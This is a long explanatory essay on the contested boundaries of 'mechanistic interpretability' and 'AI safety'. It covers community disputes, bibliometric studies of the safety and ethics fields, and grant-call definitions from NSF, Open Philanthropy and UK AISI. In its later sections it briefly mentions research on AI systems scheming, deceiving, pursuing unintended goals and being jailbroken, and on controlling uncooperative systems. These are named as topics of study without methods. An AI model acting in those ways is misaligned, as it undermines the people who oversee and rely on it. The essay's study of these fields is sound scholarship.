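Of the four examples, perhaps only induction heads get the same answer in every column. Saphra and Wiegreffe think induction heads fail the strictest test, because a complete explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it turns the information it finds into the prediction "B". Nanda lists induction heads as an end-to-end circuit and contrasts them with curve detectors in vision models, which only produce a signal for later neurons to use. Even with the most exact definition, people still have to decide where a path begins and how much detail an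 explanation needs.

Whether a linear probe counts as MI depends on what researchers do with it and who they are. If they alter the activations that the probe relies on and the model's output changes as predicted, they have causal evidence, and the work can meet the narrow technical definition. If someone from the MI community trains the same probe, the work meets the narrow cultural definition, but its status under the technical definitions doesn't change. Members of that community do use probes. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as a simple and boring technique that works.

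Behavioural testing counts as mechanistic interpretability (MI) only under the broadest definition, and only if one considers it interpretability research at all. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the division between mechanistic and behavioural methods is misleading. Biologists usually begin by describing the behaviour they want to explain, and patterns of error can rule out some possible mechanisms. This is a good reason for MI researchers to run behavioural tests, but the technical definitions can still exclude such tests because they don't explain what happens inside the model.

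Induction heads and ROME make the most useful comparison. Both meet the narrow and the broad technical definitions, so neither definition explains why Nanda's guide would include one and leave out the other.

### Why count the technique but not the paper?

Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability (MI), but not ROME, the paper he credited with the technique. He partly anticipated Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation that the boundary was cultural. He wrote that MI was young, that the line between it and other interpretability research was "somewhat fuzzy", and that MI mostly felt distinct to him in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence people cared about. He warned readers that he was biased.

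One defence of Nanda's classification does not depend on who belongs to the field. Using a field's technique for another purpose does not make the work part of that field, just as an art restorer who uses X-rays is not doing physics. Nanda defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network from its weights to an algorithm that people can understand. Meng and colleagues wanted to edit facts, which is possible without understanding the algorithm that retrieves them.

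This defence is reasonable, but it makes the boundary a matter of degree. One of Nanda's favourite examples of MI is a study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research of how a small language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". That study also relied mainly on evidence from patching and similar interventions, which Nanda considered somewhat less rigorous than reading an algorithm from the weights. It explains far more of the computation than ROME does, but both leave part of it unexplained.

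Nanda's guide also gives ROME too much credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Jesse Vig's and Atticus Geiger's groups both applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, and that Geiger's group presented its paper at BlackboxNLP. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-founded that workshop, co-wrote both Vig's paper and ROME.

David Bau, another of ROME's authors, later became part of the MI community by any reasonable standard. He helped organise the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop in 2024 and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems. If community membership decides whether a paper counts as MI, ROME's status could have changed between 2022 and 2025 even though the paper stayed the same.

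### Two communities with different habits

The two groups had different reasons for studying language models. Many NLP researchers came to the subject through linguistics and wanted to know, for example, whether a model represents the structure of a sentence. Many people in MI came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that language models could threaten human existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. (Since 2021 the MATS training programme has been one of their main ways into the field.)

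NLP researchers submitted papers to peer-reviewed ACL conferences and to BlackboxNLP. Until mid-2023, MI researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some in the alignment community opposed publishing MI research because they feared it would help companies build more dangerous systems. Bereska and Gavves still described the most accessible introductions to the field as scattered across blog posts and lists in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

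Each group could therefore misread the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that MI researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from MI forums as a lack of interest. In fact, many NLP researchers did not know the forums existed. The ACL also contributed to the distance between the groups by restricting how authors could circulate and publicise papers before review, which discouraged people used to posting results immediately. It has since dropped that policy.

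BlackboxNLP's organisers tried to bring the groups together. Belinkov publicly invited MI researchers to submit papers, and the 2023 workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where the divide came up. Nanda conceded there that MI researchers were engaging more with academic conferences, but not with the specialised NLP venues. MI researchers preferred general machine-learning conferences and set up their own workshops, including one at ICML in 2024.

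### Did MI researchers ignore earlier work?

When mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at academic conferences in 2023, NLP researchers complained that they were seeing old ideas. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in one post had appeared in earlier papers, most of which the post did not acknowledge, and that this was "not atypical". Michael Saxon complained that many people who studied language models did not engage with the ACL literature, but he also blamed the ACL's own restrictions for making its researchers less visible.

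Belinkov made the most specific complaint. He wrote that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models was important but failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the earlier work included direct precedents and better baselines.

Whether this paper should count against MI is less clear. Hendrycks later accused the field of being reductionist, a charge that Williams and colleagues reject. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that some researchers they place in the MI community do not call their own work MI. A critic who uses the narrow cultural definition can therefore blame MI for papers that MI researchers would not call MI.

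Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote the main account of this dispute, and they belong to one side of it. Both are NLP interpretability researchers, and they cite their own papers among the earlier work. They published their history in the November 2024 BlackboxNLP proceedings, which Belinkov co-edited. But they discussed the paper with both Olah and Nanda, and they credit the MI community with making interpretability popular.

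Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence for the complaints comes from social media posts. Researchers who feel slighted are more likely to post than those who found their work properly cited, and Saphra and Wiegreffe chose which posts to quote. They also sorted authors into communities by background and network, without checking whether other people would have sorted them the same way. Their account is good evidence that people used the name inconsistently and that some NLP researchers resented how MI researchers treated their work. We cannot tell from it what share of MI papers overlooked relevant research, or whether newcomers to other fields do better.

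Citation data could test this. Without knowing who wrote a paper on, say, probing, experts could list the earlier work it ought to mention, then compare how much of that work MI and NLP authors cite. No one appears to have published such a comparison. The nearest data are in *From Insights to Actions* (2024), which uses citation counts and a survey to measure how much interpretability research has influenced the rest of NLP. This is a different question, because research could influence NLP and still be unknown to people in MI.

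According to the study's review of related research, NLP papers mostly cite work from the preceding five years. An MI paper from 2023 might therefore have left out the pioneering studies of 2016 and 2017 even if its authors had spent their careers in NLP. But this does not answer Belinkov's complaint, which was about more recent work.

Individual documents give mixed evidence on whether mechanistic interpretability researchers acknowledged related work. In his 2020 slides, Olah cited five examples of research on meaningful neurons or combinations of neurons, three of which studied text. Nanda recommended a survey of methods for studying a network's internals and an introduction to "BERTology", the large body of research on an earlier Google language model. But he also credited activation patching to the wrong paper, and readers who learned the technique from his popular guide probably repeated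 the mistake.

### What the newcomers added

Complaints about reinvention can obscure how much was new. NLP researchers had described the functions of individual attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one word to another. The induction-heads report explained how pairs of heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the discovery excited NLP researchers too. Anthropic's researchers also found that induction heads form during a short period of training in which the model's predictions improve unusually fast.

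Redwood's study of John and Mary went further, identifying 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that together produce the right name. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others stop later heads from copying that name, so they copy the remaining one, "Mary". Nanda concedes that the researchers picked a task unusually easy to interpret, which critics compare to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight. But he had not been sure beforehand that even this task would be manageable.

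Nanda's appeal to "research taste" had some substance. MI researchers tended to try to explain completely how one model did one narrow task, which was less common elsewhere, though he admitted many exceptions on both sides. A taste for certain projects is a legitimate reason to form a community, though a poor way to decide whether someone else's paper belongs.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, says MI also grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and employs Olah there, credits him with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open the "black box" of neural networks. Amodei admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has influenced his view. His claim is easier to defend for vision than for language, where the annual BlackboxNLP workshop was already running when Olah's first essay on circuits appeared.

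### Why NLP researchers took the name

Despite the complaints, many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat this as an unsurprising response to incentives. Students were looking for supervisors, and charities were offering grants. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, reported in 2024 that when he asked incoming PhD students which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability. A professor who had studied language models' internals for years had an obvious reason to use the term that attracted these students.

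Scientists had adopted the name "nanotechnology" in much the same way, but its early promoters then tried to narrow the definition. Nanda instead welcomed the newcomers to mechanistic interpretability. He wrote in 2024 that people with no apparent connection to effective altruism were now using the term, and that he was happy to see the field grow.

Saphra and Wiegreffe infer the newcomers' motives from their circumstances and do not quote anyone who adopted the name to attract students or money. Some newcomers may have thought the name fitted, since most of their research was already mechanistic under the broad technical definition. Others may have wanted MI researchers to read their papers, a motive that concerns credibility more than funding. If a laboratory gained applicants or readers after adopting the name, it would also be hard to attribute the gain to the name, because interest in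 language models was growing rapidly in the same years.

The two groups remained separate despite sharing a name. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that the name gives an impression of unity while the groups continue to duplicate each other's research. When they presented the paper in November 2024, they declared on one slide that "we are all mechanistic now", but they also asked the audience for a show of hands from those who identified with the NLP interpretability community, and then from those who identified with the mechanistic one.

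## Safety, ethics and the counting of the field, 2021 to 2026

The dispute over "mechanistic" divided people who studied the same models. People in AI safety and AI ethics disagree about a larger question, which harms from AI deserve attention first, and have mostly worked on it in different places.

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The next year Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm American health systems relied on referred too few Black patients for extra care. Two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT and AIES, became the field's main venues.

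AI safety developed largely outside universities. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues call the people involved an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They write that four activities hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI's progress, research, and prize competitions. A student could join a forum, choose a problem because a forecast makes it look urgent, and win a prize for a paper about it without meeting anyone who studies discrimination. According to a notice for a talk on this research at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, members now work throughout the tech industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures them a continuing voice in the global debate about AI.

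Ahmed and colleagues describe safety practitioners as people who generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. That description excludes an engineer who stops self-driving cars from crashing, though many people would call the work AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that there is hardly any comparable study of AI ethics. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences and methods, so nobody knows which community is more closed.

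### What each side says about the other

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the main objection to AI safety the "distraction argument". Its proponents argue that concern about improbable future catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from harms that AI is already doing, mostly to marginalised people. They say these people are made to wait for justice until the speculative danger has passed. Some ethics researchers add that fears of losing control of AI assume it works much better than it often does. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics.

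People worried about extinction reply that its scale makes it more important than other harms. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quote two examples from 2023. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton called digital intelligence that surpasses people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro see such remarks as dismissive, but the argument behind them is that extinction would also kill everyone who now suffers discrimination. Its strength depends on how likely extinction is and on whether research can make it less likely.

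Engineers also complain that calls for justice or inclusion in AI ethics may be right but often don't specify what someone building a model should change. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument".

The distraction argument also assumes that safety research used up resources that ethics research would otherwise have received, which neither side has established. If a donor cares only about extinction, ending that donor's grants would not free any money for audits of hiring software. The two fields more plausibly compete for public attention, since a minister has limited time for AI. Roytburg and Miller ask whether the two groups work together and decline to judge either argument.

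### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They labelled papers that matched only one list as safety or ethics, and the 609 that matched both as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using the keywords in all their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

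They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed inside one field. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. Both shares are lower than the overall figure because each link between the fields counts against both fields' shares but only once in the total. The percentages imply that, out of every 1,000 links, about 469 were between safety researchers, 362 between ethics researchers and 169 between the two fields. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have been between the two fields.

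However, the method exaggerates the separation. An author's label comes from the same papers that create the links, so two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which does not correct for this. Also, 51 percent of the authors in the network matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages fit a network with only two groups, so these authors must have been assigned to one group or left out of the calculation. Roytburg and Miller do not explain which.

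The abstract also contains the claim that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the results measure authors rather than papers. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1 percent of these chains ran through the 5 percent of authors with the most collaborators. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their field, so the concentration is mostly not specific to safety and ethics.

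Another of their measurements points to a modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. In 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, the two are linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random. But only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly nearer to safety researchers than to each other.

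### Who discusses whose ideas

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers discuss, because co-authorship doesn't reliably show whether researchers engage with each other's ideas. They used 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES to represent ethics. Since safety has no comparable conferences, they combined an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers with preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers.

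GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The first was for how directly the paper engaged with the other field's positions, and the second for how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Of the 3,536 papers with a full text available, 95.4 percent scored low on both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divide the remaining 163 into three groups:

- In 72 papers, concerns from both fields appear side by side, but the authors hardly discuss the other field's positions.
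- In 59 papers, which they call "critical bridging", the authors engage with the other field and build something that serves both.
- In 32 papers, the authors engage with the other field mainly to reject it. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do this.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the large remaining category, "disengagement", as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a low score cannot show that, because someone who proves a theorem about fair lending has no particular reason to mention AI takeover. A better indicator may be that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's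 explanations and changed some of their own scores.

About a quarter of the 59 bridging papers deal with reward models, which predict people's ratings, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Safety researchers need to know how to put values into a system, and ethics researchers ask whose values those are, so reward models are a natural subject for both. None of the bridging papers is about making models resist attacks, which a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

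### How large is the safety field?

All of these studies depend on a definition of safety. Silva and Oduro state theirs unusually clearly, and they publish enough detail to show how much their results change under a different one.

The study covered 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten leading conferences, seven in machine learning and language processing and three in ethics. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, the reliability and explanation of ordinary models, and everything else. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A second DeepSeek model then removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

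Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, or 6 percent, over the same period, and safety overtook ethics in 2025.

More than a third of the safety papers, 761, are about interpretability. Silva and Oduro's rules count such work as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason, even if it studies a toy model. The abstracts of only 2 percent of interpretability papers mention harm to people. Some of the researchers surely hope to prevent a catastrophe, but a paper by a linguist who wants to know how a model represents grammar could also count as safety. A reader who thinks interpretability belongs to basic science would exclude these papers.

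Other readers would count more papers as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. The closest match in Silva and Oduro's tables is safety and ethics combined.

| Definition of safety research | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
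|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro's, without interpretability | 1,421 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Silva and Oduro's | 2,182 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini's (approximate) | 6,408 | 9.2% | 5.1% | 12.4% |

(The yearly shares in the first row also leave out a few papers on monitoring, which Silva and Oduro group with interpretability.)

The choice of definition affects the total, whether safety overtook ethics, and how fast the field appears to have grown. If interpretability papers are excluded, safety had about 865 papers in 2025 and did not overtake ethics. The field's share of all papers grew about 2.4 times in five years under the broadest definition and 13 times under Silva and Oduro's.

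The last row is a rough estimate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would exclude some ethics research, because questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what justice requires for people already harmed, are not mainly about reducing harm. Excluding everything that Silva and Oduro file under philosophical foundations, accountability and transparency, or participation and power removes 701 papers and lowers the share to 8.2 percent. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include much of the work on making ordinary models reliable. Silva and Oduro give no total for that class, but a comparison in their appendix implies at least 830 papers. Adding those to the 6,408 would raise the share to 10.4 percent.

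A much narrower definition of safety would count only the 28 papers in the six years that deal mainly with controlling uncooperative AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Silva and Oduro find this surprisingly few for a field whose researchers justify it by the danger of catastrophe. The figure leaves out 113 papers on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, a topic many researchers pursue because of the same danger. It also leaves out preprints and workshop papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints to their collection because so much recent safety research appears only in that form.

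### Can a language model do the counting?

Silva and Oduro checked their classifier against Gemma, a model from Google. The two agreed on 98 percent of papers when deciding whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and on 85 percent when deciding whether the concern was central enough to count. Most papers pass this second test, so the two would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 on this test.

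One of the two researchers then read the sampled papers on which the models disagreed. In 30 disputes over whether to keep a paper, the researcher sided with the study's model 12 times. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper it should have dropped, though the second stage probably removed some of these. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any mistake they shared would have been missed. Given these errors, safety's 69-paper lead over ethics in 2025 is too small to rely on, but the rise from 34 to 1,282 is far too large for them to explain.

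The classification rules may explain part of the rise. Under Silva and Oduro's scheme, research on defending a model against malicious inputs counts as reliability if the model recognises images, but as safety if it is a large language model. Many researchers switched from image models to language models during these years, so the same sort of work could have moved into the safety class. The classifier also used only titles and abstracts, so the count would rise if researchers began to describe familiar work as AI safety because the name had become popular.

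A direct comparison shows how far two reasonable definitions can diverge. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Their own model put just 27 percent of them in its safety class, 31 percent in reliability, 32 percent in general machine learning and 10 percent in ethics. Roytburg and Miller had included robustness and other traditional engineering topics, and their keyword list probably also caught papers that use words like "safety" in another sense. The two teams agreed about 81 percent of the ethics papers, so the boundary of safety seems to be the less settled of the two. (Anyone who counts safety researchers instead of papers has to make the same choices.)

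### The argument for one wide field

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people should adopt their broad definition because it would be better than the alternatives at explaining what the accepted examples of safety research have in common and at helping to reduce harm. They do not claim that most people already use it.

They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A method for making a model follow its developers' wishes can prevent insults as well as attacks on a power grid. The causes of these harms also overlap. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. A definition limited to future catastrophes separates problems that researchers could study together. They also reject the view that AI safety is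 just a branch of engineering, since that would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

To argue for the second job, they first compare imaginary research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, so it gives low priority to anything else, however useful. The first community should therefore prevent more harm.

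This is almost true by definition, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first community chooses projects well. A real field that widened its name might not choose any better. Reviewers would have to compare a project that could slightly lower the risk of extinction with one that would certainly help some job applicants, and people who disagree about the probability of extinction would rank them differently. To the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose out, Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it doesn't. Someone who thinks it does has reason to want a field where reviewers don't have to reopen the question with every grant.

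Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best practical argument is about gatekeeping. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, but only one might describe the results as a step towards controlling future systems. If safety means preventing future catastrophes, only that team's paper belongs to the field. The teams that describe their work this way will mostly be those that already share the community's fears. This would be a label effect in the strict sense, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini call it a likely consequence and give no example.

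They recommend that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms publish in the same places, that companies not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that safety funders consider projects that never mention catastrophe.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the concept of safety has widened without judging the change. They borrow "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. The term later spread horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as harassment of adults at work, and vertically, to milder cases such as unrepeated or unintended acts.

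Fearnley and Habli compare AI safety with the older discipline of safety science, which covers systems such as aircraft and power stations. In safety science, a system is usually considered safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the concept of safety has spread horizontally to cover unjust social systems and the risk of extinction, and vertically from death, injury and severe psychological damage to milder effects on mood and wellbeing, such as overdependence on a chatbot. They attribute this mainly to the technology, because a chatbot that talks to millions of people can do kinds of harm that a braking system cannot.

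On this account, both sides of the dispute are newcomers, because safety engineers traditionally assessed neither discrimination nor extinction. The argument is stronger for discrimination than for extinction, since death has always been the central concern of safety engineering and extinction is death on the largest scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes people losing the ability to shape their own future, which aircraft engineers never had to consider.

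The direction in which the meaning of "AI safety" has expanded also depends on the starting point. Many of the people who promoted the name feared extinction from the outset, so if the history starts with them, ordinary engineering safety is the later addition.

Fearnley and Habli see advantages in a broad concept of safety. It requires assessors to consider more of a system's effects and how they interact. It could also improve the safety case, a developer's documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When "safe" could mean many things, the developer has to state which harms the argument covers, and to whom.

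A concept can also become too broad to be useful. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the governments' declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this with asking the American agency for workplace safety to prevent discrimination and protect people from layoffs as well. One can accept his comparison and still think discrimination matters, because the United States has a different agency for it, with different expertise and legal powers.

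### The case for a separate field

Albergotti's example suggests a reason to keep safety narrow that does not depend on ranking harms. Specialists make progress on problems that need their own methods, and some problems in each field have hardly any counterpart in the other. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, safety researchers did most of the work on AI agents that collude with each other and on outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal, while ethics researchers did most of the work on people who cannot appeal automated decisions and on software that manages workers. A reviewer who is expert in one of these subjects may be a poor judge of work from the other field.

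Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more collaboration between the communities, but they too warn against forcing them to merge. Separate groups can follow independent lines of inquiry, and merging might dilute both. They recommend working together on specific problems, such as what a test of an AI system can establish, where researchers on both sides have raised similar doubts.

A close community can also work faster. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research. He said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". People who know each other can share a result the same day and judge it without a formal review.

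In the worked count, the broad definition gives 6,408 AI safety papers, of which 28, less than half a percent, are on the four catastrophic topics. An official who hears only the total might assume that the danger of losing control is well studied. A narrow name makes it easier to see how little work there is, provided that the people who use it work on the narrow problem. Silva and Oduro's own safety class would not meet that condition, because it includes hundreds of interpretability papers.

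### Who loses from exclusion

Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with people whose injuries the definition excludes. They found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their own rules normally classify research on social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore also recorded each paper's vocabulary, regardless of its class. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the language of safety.

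Some of these papers report that a common kind of safety measure, removing toxic language from models, can work against racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A filter might block a harmless message because of its dialect. The papers present this as an ethical problem, so an engineer who follows only the safety literature could build the same fault into a new filter and harm users who had no say in how researchers divided up their subject.

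The boundary also appears in company policy. Many AI developers publish frameworks listing capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, that would require them to add safeguards or stop. Silva and Oduro report that most include no such trigger for discrimination, however widespread, and name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. They conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not how severely. Their counts cannot establish that companies drew the line for this reason. Companies may have chosen these dangers because one incident could kill thousands of people, and may handle discrimination under other policies. But if those policies are weaker, people who suffer discrimination are worse off whatever the companies' reasons.

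Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that experts on bias, privacy or misinformation will have less say in policy and receive lower priority when "safety" excludes their work, though they do not measure either loss. Alignment researchers have also faced exclusion. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed people who worked on alignment as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra compared the suspicion to what one feels towards someone recruiting for a religion.

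The safety community's separateness weakens the scrutiny of its work. According to an article in Transformer, safety researchers often release work on their own forums, where discussion is quick and detailed but most participants share the same assumptions. The article cites critics who compared research on AI scheming with studies of language in apes 50 years ago, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. Transformer had little to gain from this criticism, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a leading funder of AI safety.

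Officials may use the word "safety" for different things in the laws and policies they write. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that did not become law. In the Blueprint, safety includes protection from discrimination and depends on independent audits. The bill mainly addressed mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a boundary object. The two texts clearly show disagreement over its meaning, but they are weaker evidence of the shared working arrangements that Star and Griesemer's concept also requires.

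Including everyone under one name would also create problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition still leaves out research on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, which is central to much of AI ethics. Silva and Oduro want safety researchers to confront racism, but they warn against using their results to argue for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". In their data, 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated measurements and about 1 percent study people. If the combined field adopted these methods as its standard, reviewers could reject the interviews, audits and case studies that researchers used to discover many of these harms.

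## Labels in grant calls and government institutes, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can use "safety" or "alignment" loosely in a paper, but funders must write down what the words cover so that their staff can decide which proposals qualify. From 2023, several large funders published such definitions. In 2025, the British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes, and American officials searched research grants for words they disliked.

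A label may decide who is eligible for money, change what research people do, or change only how they describe it, and these effects are easy to confuse. The funders' documents provide direct evidence about eligibility. Establishing the other two effects requires evidence of what applicants did next, which is much scarcer.

### Three grant calls

In its 2023 call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a leading public funder of American computer science, offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. It wanted systems that cope with uncertainty, rare extreme events and human error, and gave examples from medicine, criminal justice and finance. Applicants did not have to be concerned about human extinction, but NSF also wanted to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", which other funders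 would call misalignment.

NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", the programme's initials, and to include sections headed "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation". It returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections. The headings were easy to add, but applicants also had to define the safety property they wanted, state the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it.

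NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tests, which amounts to a rule against safetywashing. It also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. Suppose a team has a method that keeps a self-driving car's vision system accurate when the image changes slightly. The method might help with rain on the lens or with a road sign that a vandal has altered to fool the car. The team could apply only if it presented the method as a way to handle rain rather than vandalism. It would also have to test the method on rain, so the choice of words would change the experiments a little.

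Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, announced a larger programme in early 2025. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) described its plan to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of research. The foundation's main concern was that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people, and it warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to this concern. It also admitted that the list of areas was biased towards subjects its own evaluators knew.

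Open Philanthropy set conditions for each area in a separate guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025). One area covered jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules. Proposals had to study cases in which a model competently pursues a harmful goal. The foundation excluded hallucinations and honest mistakes because it expected them to fade as models improved. It also preferred proposals about violations that nobody is trying to cause, describing itself as more interested in "safety" than "security".

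Elsewhere in the guide, the foundation narrowed the term "unlearning", which usually means making a model forget something, such as how to grow a dangerous virus. Under the foundation's definition, the method has to withstand an opponent who has the model's weights and some of the deleted facts and tries to recover the rest. A researcher whose method only stops a model from mentioning the facts could still call it unlearning in a paper, but could not get funding for it in this area.

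The third funder is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the goal as ensuring that powerful AI systems "reliably act as we intend them to". The fund pays for research on designing systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and on stopping systems that do. It puts both under "alignment", whereas in 2018 Christiano had used "alignment" for the first aim and "control" for methods that include the second.

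Applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project had up to 500 words to explain the problem and its importance, and relevance was the first of five criteria they had to meet. Some asked whether work on software security or data privacy was in scope. The institute gave the same answer for each in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025): "If linked to AI safety and security risks, then yes."

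| | NSF, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | UK AISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned total | $20 million over two years | About $40 million in five months | £15 million at launch |
| Size of a grant | Up to $1.5 million | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| What the money is for | Systems that stay reliable in unexpected conditions | Understanding and preventing AI systems' pursuit of unwanted goals | Making AI act as intended, and containing it if it does not |
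| Main exclusions | Defence against attackers; safety as a by-product of performance | Vary by area; for jailbreaks, hallucinations and honest mistakes | Security or privacy work with no link to AI safety and security risks |
| How applicants show relevance | Four compulsory sections | Criteria for each area; sometimes a link to the funder's concerns | A short problem statement |

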